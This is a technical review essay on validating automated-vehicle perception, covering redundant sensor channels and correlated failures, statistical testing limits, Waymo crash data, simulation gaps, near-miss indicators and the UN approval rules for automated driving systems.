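When channels disagree, the car needs a rule for deciding whether to brake. Suppose each channel misses 1 obstacle in 10,000 and falsely signals for braking on 1 in 1,000 stretches of clear road, and that all errors are independent.

| Rule | Missed obstacles | False braking |
|---|---|---|
| One channel only | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Either of two may brake | 1 in 100 million | About 1 in 500 |
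| Both of two must agree | About 1 in 5,000 | 1 in a million |
| Two of three must agree | About 3 in 100 million | About 3 in a million |

Compared with a single channel, letting either of two channels trigger braking doubles false braking, while requiring both to agree doubles the number of missed obstacles. A majority vote reduces both kinds of error but needs a third channel.

In *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, Machida (2019) reports that three neural networks made three, zero and four errors when classifying 45 pictures of Belgian stop signs. A car that stopped whenever any network reported a stop sign would have missed none of the 45. It would have missed two if it required a majority vote, and five if it required all three networks to agree.

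Sources disagree about how much false braking matters. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, treats it as a matter of comfort, because it causes no crash as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. Drivers do not always do so, and Jackson and colleagues call emergency braking on a highway with no obstacle clearly unacceptable. A designer can compromise by having the car slow gently when one channel reports an obstacle and brake hard when both do, but gentle braking may not stop the car in time if a pedestrian is already close.

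Disagreements between channels are often easier to handle in other industries. In a Swedish railway system, two programs controlled the signals, which turned red whenever the programs disagreed. A train can wait at a red signal, but a self-driving car cannot safely stop on a motorway every time its channels disagree.

### The arithmetic of shared failures

Let $p$ be the probability that the better channel misses an obstacle, and let $\alpha$ be the share of those misses in which the other channel misses it too. Machida's *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems* (2019) gives

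$$P(\text{both miss})=\alpha\,p.$$

If the channels are independent, $\alpha$ is the other channel's miss rate. Two channels that each miss 1 encounter in 10,000 would then both miss 1 in 100 million. If instead 5% of failures are shared, the joint rate is $0.05\times 0.0001$, or 5 in a million, which is 500 times worse. The second channel still makes a missed obstacle 20 times less likely, compared with 10,000 times under independence.

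Improving each channel does not remove the problem of shared misses. If both channels' miss rates fall tenfold and the shared portion of misses stays at 5%, the joint miss rate also falls tenfold, whereas it would fall a hundredfold if the channels failed independently.

A majority vote among three channels is just as vulnerable to shared failures. If each pair shares 5% of its failures, at least two channels fail together in 5 to 15 encounters per million, depending on how often all three do.

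Two channels can fail together even if they share no faulty part, because some encounters are hard for both. Suppose a vehicle meets 1 in 100 obstacles in thick fog, where each channel independently misses 1 in 100, and neither channel misses any in clear air. Each channel then misses 1 obstacle in 10,000 overall, but both miss the same obstacle 1 time in a million, which is 100 times the rate an engineer would get by multiplying the two overall rates.

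### Independently written programs

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested software engineers' hope that separate teams would make different mistakes. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the task with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million random cases and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

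Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right in 99% of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can fail when the computer rounds. More than one overlooked one of the ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Programs from different universities shared faults, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several of its faults with others.

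Some pairs of programs failed almost independently. Programs 6 and 22 failed together 15 times, compared with 11 expected if their failures were independent, but programs 3 and 20 failed together 325 times, compared with two expected. A good result for one pair of channels is therefore poor evidence about another pair.

Knight and Leveson's experiment is convincing evidence that developing versions separately does not guarantee that they fail independently. The programs were short, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result applied to all software or that multiple versions are useless. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they complained that some supporters of multi-version programming had described their work inaccurately.

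### Shared errors between networks

Neural networks share errors too. In another of Machida's experiments, a neural network and two older kinds of classifier were trained on the same 60,000 handwritten digits. On 10,000 new digits, the neural network made 109 errors and the others made 293 and 296. All three were wrong on 66 digits, whereas the expected number would be less than one if their errors were independent. A majority vote made 193 errors, more than the neural network alone, because the two weaker classifiers sometimes outvoted it when it was right.

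Gottschalk and colleagues varied the networks more systematically. They measured the correlation between two networks' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. For handwritten letters, the correlation was 0.71 when both networks learned from the same images and 0.58 when they learned from separate ones. Changing the networks' design or starting weights made almost no difference. An extra training penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%.

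They also trained five networks separately on the same letters. Their majority vote was right 92% of the time, barely better than the 91% of a single network. If the networks' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right more than 99% of the time. On the letters that a pair of networks classified most confidently, their errors coincided almost completely, so one network could rarely correct the other's mistakes.

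Different views helped much more. When five networks were each given images of three-dimensional digits from a different angle, the average correlation was about 0.25. These were simple networks and toy images, so the exact figures do not carry over to cars. Still, the pattern suggests that a developer gains more from giving two networks different inputs than from giving them different designs.

### Shared errors between camera and lidar

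Cao and colleagues ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on the same street scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. For each of 187,544 labelled objects, they recorded whether both detectors, one or neither found it. The last two columns of the table show the joint misses expected if the detectors failed independently, calculated from the study's figures, and the joint misses observed.

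| Distance from car | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both, if independent | Both, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |

The detectors missed the same objects more often than they would by chance, even among objects at similar distances. Within 10 m, the camera detector missed a third of the objects that the lidar detector had missed. Adding the camera still reduced the share of objects missed at that range from 15.6% to 5.2%.

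These miss rates cover every labelled object in single frames, including partly hidden ones, and an object counts as found only if the predicted box overlaps the true one sufficiently. They do not show how often a car would fail to brake, because a car approaching a pedestrian has many frames in which to detect them. The results also come from one pair of detectors, and Cao and colleagues found that stronger detectors jointly missed fewer objects.

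Camera and lidar detectors can also both fail at the edge of the sensors' view. *CrossTracker* (2024), a system that uses camera and lidar tracks to correct each other, lost a car there because neither detector had found it.

There is less evidence about radar. Cao and colleagues leave it to future work, and Possenti and colleagues report that researchers have studied radar faults much less than camera and lidar faults. They also list causes of failure that have little to do with how a sensor works, such as heat and vibration, which can shift sensors out of alignment, and timing errors, which can make two sensors record different moments. If three kinds of sensor share a roof rack and a clock, developers still have to rule out common causes of failure.

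### Mobileye's two subsystems

Mobileye, an Israeli company that develops driving systems for carmakers, built its design around separate channels. Its *True Redundancy* describes one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone. The combined vehicle uses the camera subsystem as its backbone and adds the radar and lidar subsystem for safety. In April 2022 the company announced that its test vehicles in Israel were driving with both subsystems, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Mobileye AVs integrate True Redundancy sensor suite for hands-free operation in Israel*.

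Weast, who worked for Mobileye's then owner, Intel, argued that if each subsystem fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, and the two are independent, both fail together once in 100 million hours. Driving a hundred test cars for a few months could demonstrate the 10,000-hour figure for each subsystem, but nobody could drive long enough to demonstrate the combined figure directly. In *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy*, Mobileye likewise promises that validation will need tens of thousands of hours of data instead of millions.

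The claim depends on independence. If the subsystems share 5% of their failures, both fail once in 200,000 hours. Weast puts injury crashes by human drivers at one in 50,000 hours, so the car would do four times better than a human instead of 2,000 times better. (Weast's paper gives 10,000 times, which does not match its own figures.)

Gottschalk and colleagues' analysis undercuts the promised saving in data, though it does not discuss Mobileye. To get the full benefit of two channels, a developer has to show that the correlation between their failures is about as small as each channel's failure rate. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing this takes roughly as much data as testing the combined system directly.

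The design still has advantages over fusion. Each subsystem can drive the car on its own, so the car can still perceive its surroundings if mud covers the cameras. Testers can also measure each subsystem's failures separately, which they cannot do inside a fused network. However, each subsystem has to work without information that fusion would have given it. Shared parts also remain a concern. Weast describes a typical sensing system that also relies on a detailed map, and an error in a map that both subsystems used could cause errors in both.

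The amount of redundancy may also vary around the car. Mobileye's *Radar & LiDAR Autonomous Driving Sensors* proposes cameras and radar on all sides but only one forward-facing lidar, to keep costs down. To the sides and rear, the radar-lidar subsystem would then consist of radar alone.

### Can cameras be enough?

SlashGear's *Watch the video Mobileye says casts doubt on every other autonomous car* reports that Tesla CEO Elon Musk has dismissed lidar as unnecessary and too expensive. Mobileye considers camera-based driving essential but insufficient. It believes cameras alone could make a car safer than a human driver, but not by enough for the public to accept it.

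One argument for using only cameras is that cheaper cars can bring any safety benefit to more people. People also drive mainly by sight, so a car without lidar is not unsafe in principle. And if every sensor can trigger the brakes, each extra one adds false alarms. But darkness or low sun can affect every camera at once, and adding more cameras or networks does little to fix that.

Cao and colleagues' data give some support for adding a second sensor. Their lidar detector found about 36% of the labelled pedestrians that the camera detector had missed. But their camera detector was the weaker of the two, and a better one would narrow the gap between them. The study also compared detectors, not complete cars, so it cannot show whether a camera-only car can be safe enough.

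A camera-only system may turn out to be safe, but to get the car approved, its maker has to show that cameras alone meet the whole safety target. A maker that uses a second kind of sensor can accept a higher failure rate from each channel, provided that it measures how often the channels fail together.

### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can compare an image with the training data, as SMIRK's does, or compare the outputs of several networks. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) tested the second approach on lidar. Several separately trained copies of a car detector processed each scene, and the monitor accepted a detection only if the copies' uncertainty was low enough.

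On KITTI, another public driving dataset, one version of the check still accepted 1,536 boxes that had almost no overlap with any labelled car and none with any other labelled object. Some of these boxes may have contained real but unlabelled objects. On nuScenes, where the copies had only about half the planned training, their combined detections matched fewer than half of the labelled cars. Because the check only examines reported boxes, it cannot recover cars that the detectors missed. According to the paper, the results are specific to these detectors, and a product needs a test on data from its own ODD.

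False alarms are a serious problem because most driving is familiar. Suppose a monitor flags 95% of unfamiliar frames and 1% of familiar ones, and that 1 frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar. At ten frames a second, it would raise about 360 false alarms an hour, and fewer than 1 alarm in 100 would be real. SMIRK's monitor did worse than the assumed 1%, rejecting about 3% of correct detections within 50 m.

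Requiring several flagged frames in a row would remove isolated false alarms, but not those caused by something that stays in view, such as unusual clothing. It would also delay the response.

The car's response to an alarm matters as much as the alarm rate. SMIRK discards the detection, whereas an ADS could slow down or rely on another channel instead. That is safer for the pedestrian, but the car would be hard to use if it slowed several hundred times an hour.

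Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect sign of error, because a detector can recognize a person in a strange costume yet be wrong about someone in an ordinary coat. To judge a monitor, an assessor needs to know what share of the detector's dangerous errors it catches and how often it raises false alarms in normal driving, neither of which can be read from a high score for telling two datasets apart.

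### How to test claimed diversity

The basic test is to run both channels on the same hard cases and count how often they fail together.

1. **List what the channels share.** Include power, clocks, mountings, maps, training images, labels and software. Each shared item suggests a case to test.
2. **Choose the cases before seeing any results.** Cover low sun, heavy rain, dirt, unusual pedestrians and the edges of the sensors' view. Possenti and colleagues offer a free toolkit with 94 simulated faults for cameras, lidar and radar, at four levels of severity. Engineers should apply some faults to several sensors at once. Simulated faults can reveal a weakness, but they do not show how often it will occur on the road.
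3. **Record both channels in the same encounters.** Label each encounter as found by both, by one or by neither, as Cao and colleagues did for objects. A channel should count as successful only if it detects the obstacle early enough for the car to stop.
4. **Calculate the shared portion for each condition.** Suppose that in 1,000 encounters on wet nights, lidar misses 40 obstacles, the camera misses 50 and both miss 12. Independence would predict two joint misses. The camera missed 30% of the obstacles that lidar missed, and with 95% confidence the true share is below about 45%. Use the upper figure to calculate the joint failure rate.
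5. **Check whether the data can support the claim.** If the camera finds all of 60 obstacles that lidar missed, the shared portion is below 5% with 95% confidence. At one lidar miss per 10,000 encounters, collecting those 60 takes about 600,000 encounters. Showing that the shared portion is as low as 1 in 10,000, which full independence requires, would take about 30,000 lidar misses and 300 million encounters. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, reached a similar conclusion at NASA, that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required reliability is extremely high. Hard cases produce misses faster, but the result then applies only to those cases.
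6. **Test the combining rule in the complete car.** Measure missed obstacles and false braking together, because a team can improve either one by making the other worse. Repeat the joint test whenever either network changes. Retraining both on the same new images could increase the failures they share, even if each becomes more accurate.

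## Estimating the failure rate that remains

Any safety argument for learned perception rests partly on a count of failures. A proof that a car stays in its lane holds only while the perception error stays within a limit, so someone has to measure how often the error exceeds that limit. A safety case can trace a hazard to a requirement and then to a test, but the test result is a miss rate with some uncertainty. Jackson and colleagues call statistical testing the gold standard for many products because it does not depend on how they were designed. They also see this independence as its main weakness, because a tester who ignores the design cannot use it to support the safety claim or to aim tests at the weakest points.

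### From clean trials to an upper limit

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian with probability $p$ in each encounter, and the encounters are independent. The probability of $n$ encounters without a miss is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

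because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean encounters, the miss rate is probably below 1 in 100. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million clean encounters. A single miss raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so the same claim then needs 4.7 million encounters. If the team repairs the detector after the miss, it has a new detector and the count starts again.

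In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied this bound to road deaths. US traffic in 2013 had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated vehicles do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. One death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles, and measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. There were 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that automated vehicles do no worse on that measure. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot establish safety before release.

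### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. At the 2013 death rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers the mileage still too small for a statistically significant result. The table shows other outcomes. The counts in its first three rows are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

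| Crashes over the same distance | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

Waymo calculates the human figures from police records for the same cities, leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for any reported injury to account for unreported crashes, but makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

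*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study, also found a large reduction. The researchers, working for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, examined federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Operators had to report even trivial contact, so the researchers read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of crashes that met this test was 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas. Its cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often.

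The reduction in crashes depends on the city and on which crashes are counted. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the reduction at 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco, but that figure is for injury crashes, covers a longer period and uses a different benchmark. Across all cities, IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's 82%.

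Only Waymo publishes enough mileage to compare crash rates. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, therefore compared the mix of crash types, which needs no mileage and can include every operator. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56. These ratios cannot show whether driverless cars crash more or less often overall.

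Jang also describes ways the federal data can mislead. Waymo enters "None" as the driver of a driverless car, while its former competitor Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who selects "None" for 2021 to 2024 therefore gets 455 Waymo crashes and one other. Driverless cars also often travel empty, which accounts for about 42% of the apparent gap in how often a crash injures someone. Jang used a language model to classify the operators' written accounts of crashes. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle, but the model identified it as such in only 7.

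### What a fleet record says about perception

Seven pedestrian injury crashes in 271 million miles is strong evidence about Waymo's service as a whole. Suppose, for illustration, that a car has to respond to a pedestrian once every 100 miles. The fleet would then have had about 2.7 million such encounters, and we could say with 95% confidence that no more than about 5 in a million end in an injury crash.

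The detector's miss rate can't be inferred from that crash rate, because a well-designed car can have few crashes even with a mediocre detector. The camera network may have missed many people whom the lidar detected or who stepped back in time. Conversely, some of the seven crashes may have involved a person whom the car detected at once but could not avoid. The record also provides little evidence about how the same network would perform in a car with fewer sensors, or in snow, which is rare in the cities where Waymo operates.

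Crash totals can also hide a perception weakness. Jang cites a 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding in which accidents at dawn or dusk were 5.25 times as frequent for automated vehicles as for human drivers in matched conditions. Their data included driver-assistance systems, so the result may not apply to driverless cars, but it is a reason to ask for crash rates broken down by lighting. To measure the detector itself, an operator could label a random sample of recorded encounters with people and count how often each channel recognised the person in time.

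### Scenario tests and the search for failures

A fleet record comes only after the public has been exposed to the risk. Before release, developers try to learn more from each test by choosing what to test. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, define the quantity that such tests should estimate, the probability of failure in a scenario drawn at random from real operation. For $k$ types of scenario, it is

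$$P(\text{failure}) = w_1p_1+w_2p_2+\dots+w_kp_k,$$

where $w_i$ is the share of real driving that type $i$ makes up and $p_i$ is the probability that the car fails in it.

Suppose 1 pedestrian encounter in 100 is hard, such as one with a person in dark clothes at night. For hard encounters to add less than one failure per million encounters overall, the detector must miss fewer than 1 in 10,000 of them. Showing this takes 30,000 tests without a miss, instead of 3 million. But the smaller number is enough only if ordinary encounters contribute almost no failures. If the team has to establish that by testing too, it again needs about 3 million tests.

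The estimate also assumes that the weights are correct. If hard encounters make up 3 in 100 rather than 1 in 100, their contribution to the risk triples, and the sum omits any type of scenario that nobody listed. Zhao and colleagues point out that even complete coverage of a scenario catalogue does not give an estimate of risk, because coverage records which scenarios the team tried, not how often they happen.

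Search-based testing uses an algorithm to look for scenes that make the system fail. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) found this much more effective than random testing for models that interpret scenes inside a car. The failures are useful for repair, but to estimate a failure rate from them, engineers also have to know how much more often the search produces each kind of scene than traffic does. If it produces people in dark clothes 100 times as often, each failure with such a person counts as one hundredth of a failure.

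Finding and fixing more failures may not make a car much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM programs in which over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many faults of this kind would barely reduce crashes. A search that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would have found the failures that matter. A team can partly check this by planting known faults and seeing whether the search finds them.

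### Simulated images and real ones

Most such tests run in simulation, which adds the assumption that the network responds to simulated images as it would to real ones. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) tested this directly by reconstructing recorded street scenes in a simulator. It reports that detectors trained on real images achieved only 47.5% to 57.6% of their real-frame mean average precision on the matching reconstructions.

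A simulator should be judged by whether the detector fails in the same cases as it does on the road, because a higher failure rate in simulation is not necessarily a conservative estimate. The detector may miss simulated pedestrians because their skin or clothing looks artificial, yet detect a simulated person in glare whom it would miss on the road.

The in-car study rebuilt 53 simulated scenes in a real vehicle and compared the results, which agreed for 89% of the features compared. One disagreement involved a black seat belt, which could disappear against a similar colour in the simulated image. This level of agreement is good enough for finding faults early, but it cannot support a claim of a one-in-a-million failure rate, because the simulator and the real car disagree far more often than that.

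Even when a network gives the same output for a real image and its synthetic version, it may have relied on different parts of each. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) paired real street images from the KITTI dataset with synthetic versions from ten image generators. They ran three fixed networks on both, one each for steering, drivable road and lane lines. For each image, they used an optimiser to search for a small change to the pixels that would shift the network's output by a set amount. The locations of the changed pixels formed a map of the evidence behind the output, and they compared the maps for the real and synthetic images.

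For all three networks, a generator's rank for reproducing the real images or the network's real outputs was at most weakly related to its rank for map similarity. A network could therefore give the correct steering angle on both the real and generated versions of a scene while relying on lane edges in one and the sky in the other. The angles might no longer match if the weather changed. The maps also depend on the optimiser's settings, and Safaei and colleagues present them as a diagnostic aid, not a certificate.

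How good a simulator has to be depends on what it is used to test. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, considered some simulators adequate for planning and control but unsuitable for perception. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that pure simulation matched real camera input poorly and that mixed reality, which combines real and simulated elements, consistently came closer.

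A team can also measure the simulator's error and correct for it. The team runs a modest number of tests both on the road and in simulation, then adds many simulated ones. The paired tests measure the simulator's error, and the extra tests reduce random variation. With unlimited simulation, the number of real tests needed falls to a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the original, where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated results. Real tests are cut by 81% at a correlation of 0.9, but by only 25% at 0.5.

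*Sim2Val* (2025) tried this with real driving logs and a simulator that reconstructs them. For estimates of how close the car came to other vehicles at intersections, where the correlation was 0.995, 138 real samples combined with simulation gave the same precision as 807 real samples alone. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses a related method to give valid confidence intervals for the performance of robot policies.

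These methods work well for quantities that vary in every drive, such as distance. If the system misses a pedestrian only once in a million encounters, the paired tests would probably contain no real miss, so nobody could tell whether the simulator predicts one.

### Near misses as indicators

Close calls are far more common than crashes, so a fleet collects useful numbers of them sooner. Safety performance indicators include early warnings such as close calls, as well as crashes and injuries. In October 2026 the European Commission presented results for several indicators to a UN working group, according to a summary on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs. The Commission used SHRP2, a large American study of ordinary people's driving that recorded 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes.

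It used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well each indicator separated crashes from normal driving. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen crash looks more dangerous on the indicator than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, so guessing would score 0.5. Distance headway, the gap to the vehicle ahead, scored 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832.

These are good scores, but crashes are so rare that almost all alarms would be false, as with monitors for unfamiliar inputs. If 1 stretch in 100,000 ended in a crash, and an indicator flagged 80% of crashes and 20% of normal stretches (roughly an AUC of 0.883), only about 1 alarm in 25,000 would be correct. The indicators are more useful for monitoring a whole fleet, where a sudden rise in short gaps after an update would be worth investigating.

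An analyst who converts near misses into a crash rate has to assume a fixed ratio between them. The Commission's data come from human drivers, who may follow closely because they are impatient and crash because they look away. An automated car that always keeps its distance could have few near misses and still hit a person it never detected. The Commission plans to extend the work to other datasets and data collected on the road.

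A more basic problem for perception is that the car usually measures the gap with its own sensors and networks. If it fails to detect a pedestrian and passes within half a metre, it records no near miss. A second sensor, or a slower and more accurate detector that processes the recordings afterwards, could find some of these cases. *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, by British researchers at TRL, recommends combining early indicators with crash statistics because no single measure is sufficient.

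### Evidence after retraining

Each of these estimates applies to a particular version of the software. Lorenzo Strigini, one of Zhao's co-authors, says in a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) that the inference from accident-free miles assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes.

Waymo pools the crashes from all its releases because splitting them up would weaken the statistics. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's effect on road safety, but it gives less information about the newest release. If that release had driven a tenth of the pooled miles without a death, we could conclude only that it causes fewer than one death per 9 million miles, which is about ten times the human rate. Waymo assesses each candidate release separately against its own acceptance criteria.

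When an update changes only the route planner, evidence about perception can still apply, provided the car still approaches pedestrians at similar speeds and angles. Retraining produces a new network, so the old test results no longer describe it, but the team can reuse the recordings, labels and scenarios to test it.

This gives a precise condition for relying on the old miss rate. The new network's misses consist of some that the old one shared and some that are new. If $r$ is the probability that the old network finds a person and the new one does not, then

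$$p_{\text{new}} \le p_{\text{old}} + r.$$

Suppose road tests have shown with 95% confidence that $p_{\text{old}}$ is below one in a million, and the new network runs on 3 million independent recorded encounters without missing anything the old one detected. Then $r$ is also below one in a million with 95% confidence, and $p_{\text{new}}$ is below two in a million. Confidence in this combined limit is only 90%, because either of the two limits could be wrong. The recordings must represent current driving, come from the same sensors and play no part in the retraining.

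Comparing the two networks case by case also reveals regressions, which are failures that an update introduces. If the old network missed 50 people in 100,000 encounters and the new one misses 40, the total has improved, but the new network may miss 15 people whom the old one detected and detect 25 whom the old one missed. If the two networks were equally good, the new one would still do at least this much better by chance about 8% of the time. An engineer should review all 15 new misses, because the people missed could all be wheelchair users.

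Simulators can help rank versions even when their absolute scores are wrong. *DriveE2E* (2025) found that models kept their relative performance when training and testing used the same type of sensor data. This finding doesn't cover the common case of a network trained on real images and tested on simulated ones. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) reports that some simulators give different outcomes when the same test runs twice, so a team should rerun the old version before blaming the new one for a failure.

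Zhao and colleagues describe how conservative Bayesian inference can give some weight to evidence from earlier versions of a system. Engineers state only the prior beliefs they can justify, for example that they are 90% sure the new version is no worse than the old one. The method then calculates the least favourable conclusion consistent with those beliefs and the new data. Zhao and colleagues trust reliability growth models less, because these extrapolate from past improvement and can occasionally be badly wrong even for a system they have usually predicted well.

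### Errors in counting

Counting frames as independent trials is the easiest way to inflate a result. Three million frames at ten per second is only 83 hours of video, or 30,000 encounters if each lasts ten seconds. If all the frames in an encounter succeed or fail together, a test with no misses shows a miss rate below 1 in 10,000, not one in a million. When the frames are only partly dependent, a common correction divides the number of frames by $1+(m-1)c$, where $m$ is the number of frames per encounter and $c$ is the correlation between them. With $m=100$ and $c=0.5$, the 3 million frames are equivalent to about 59,000 independent trials. Encounters can also depend on one another, for instance if they all come from one city during one dry summer.

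Test images from the same drives as the training images cause a different error. If a developer shuffles all the frames and sets some aside for testing, the network may train on one frame of a pedestrian and be tested on another taken a tenth of a second later, so it can score well from memory. Splitting the data by drive is better, and splitting it by place and date is better still. Safaei and colleagues repeated their comparison on two scenes that the image generators had not trained on, and described this as a check within one dataset, not evidence about other roads.

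An average can also hide a rare group that the system almost never detects. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) describes a roadside lidar detector that ranked first on a public benchmark even though its scores for buses and motorcycles were near zero. The test data contained only 25 labelled boxes for buses and 27 for motorcycles, too few to validate either class. Even if the detector had found all 27 motorcycles, and they were independent samples, its true miss rate could still have been one in ten.

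## What UN and European approval rules ask for

In countries that use type approval, a manufacturer must submit its proofs, documents and test results to an authority that can refuse to let it sell the car. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations (WP.29) adopted two texts on automated driving systems, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. They share a technical foundation but have different legal effects.

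### When the rules apply

Regulation 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. Most members approve vehicles before sale. One authority assesses the evidence and grants the approval, and the other countries that apply the regulation recognise it, so a careless assessment in one country could let a car onto the roads in many others. At a drafting meeting in January 2026, Switzerland asked whether authorities that receive an approval would share certain powers in the draft, and the UK replied that only the granting authority would have them, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

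Regulation 185 is not yet in force. On 30 July 2026 the United Nations (2026) sent the agreement's parties a notice that still called the text a draft. The parties have six months to object, and can block the regulation if more than one-fifth of them do so (for example, 13 out of 60). Otherwise it counts as adopted and enters into force the same day, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. A country can also accept the regulation but give notice that it will not apply it from the date it enters into force.

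UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the framework would enter into force in about a month. That conflicts with the notice, and trade reports that Regulation 185 took effect in July 2026 are wrong.

GTR 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China. Twelve parties, including those three and the EU, established the GTR by consensus on 24 June, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to the forum's record of the vote reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The text has been final since then, but no manufacturer has to follow it until a country writes it into national law.

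NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each party is expected to start incorporating all or part of a global technical regulation (GTR), and to give written reasons if it finds that it cannot. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) calls GTRs non-binding templates, which slightly understates this duty on governments. Transport Canada's *United Nations Global Technical Regulation automated driving systems* goes further than NHTSA and says that Canada must develop regulations that include at least part of the GTR.

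A separate guidance document, WP.29-200-11, explains how to apply both texts, from definitions to monitoring after sale. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, a May 2026 draft offered explanations and examples without adding obligations. WP.29 received the November version only as an informal document, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) lists March 2027 as the possible adoption date. Regulation 185 could therefore take effect before its guidance has any official standing.

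### Auditing the company

The manufacturer needs a safety management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures it uses to find and control risks throughout the life of the ADS. An auditor examines this system as well as the car. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith note in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the duties extend along the supply chain. They would therefore apply to a supplier that trains the pedestrian detector.

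Under the proposed guidance, the auditor would look for a company safety policy that sets out principles and objectives, recognises the risks of the work, and describes who is responsible for safety. The policy should also contain evidence of commitment and explain how the company involves its staff. People whose decisions affect safety would need suitable qualifications and experience.

Some of the proposed changes would make the audit easier to pass. Under one described by GlobalAutoRegs, auditors would no longer expect a company to actively develop competence through structured training, but would check that it has training plans and maintains them. Another replaces "effective communication channels" with "communication channels". The stated aim was to streamline the text, but checking that a channel works takes more effort than confirming from an organisation chart that it exists.

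Before the Tempe crash, Uber knew that people crossed away from crosswalks but never turned that knowledge into a software requirement. An auditor who checked only whether a reporting channel existed might have found nothing wrong. It would be more useful for the auditor to pick a few hazards that test drivers had reported and check whether each one led to a changed requirement or a recorded reason for leaving the requirement alone.

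### The description and the safety case

The manufacturer also submits a description of the system and a safety case, which must show that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver".

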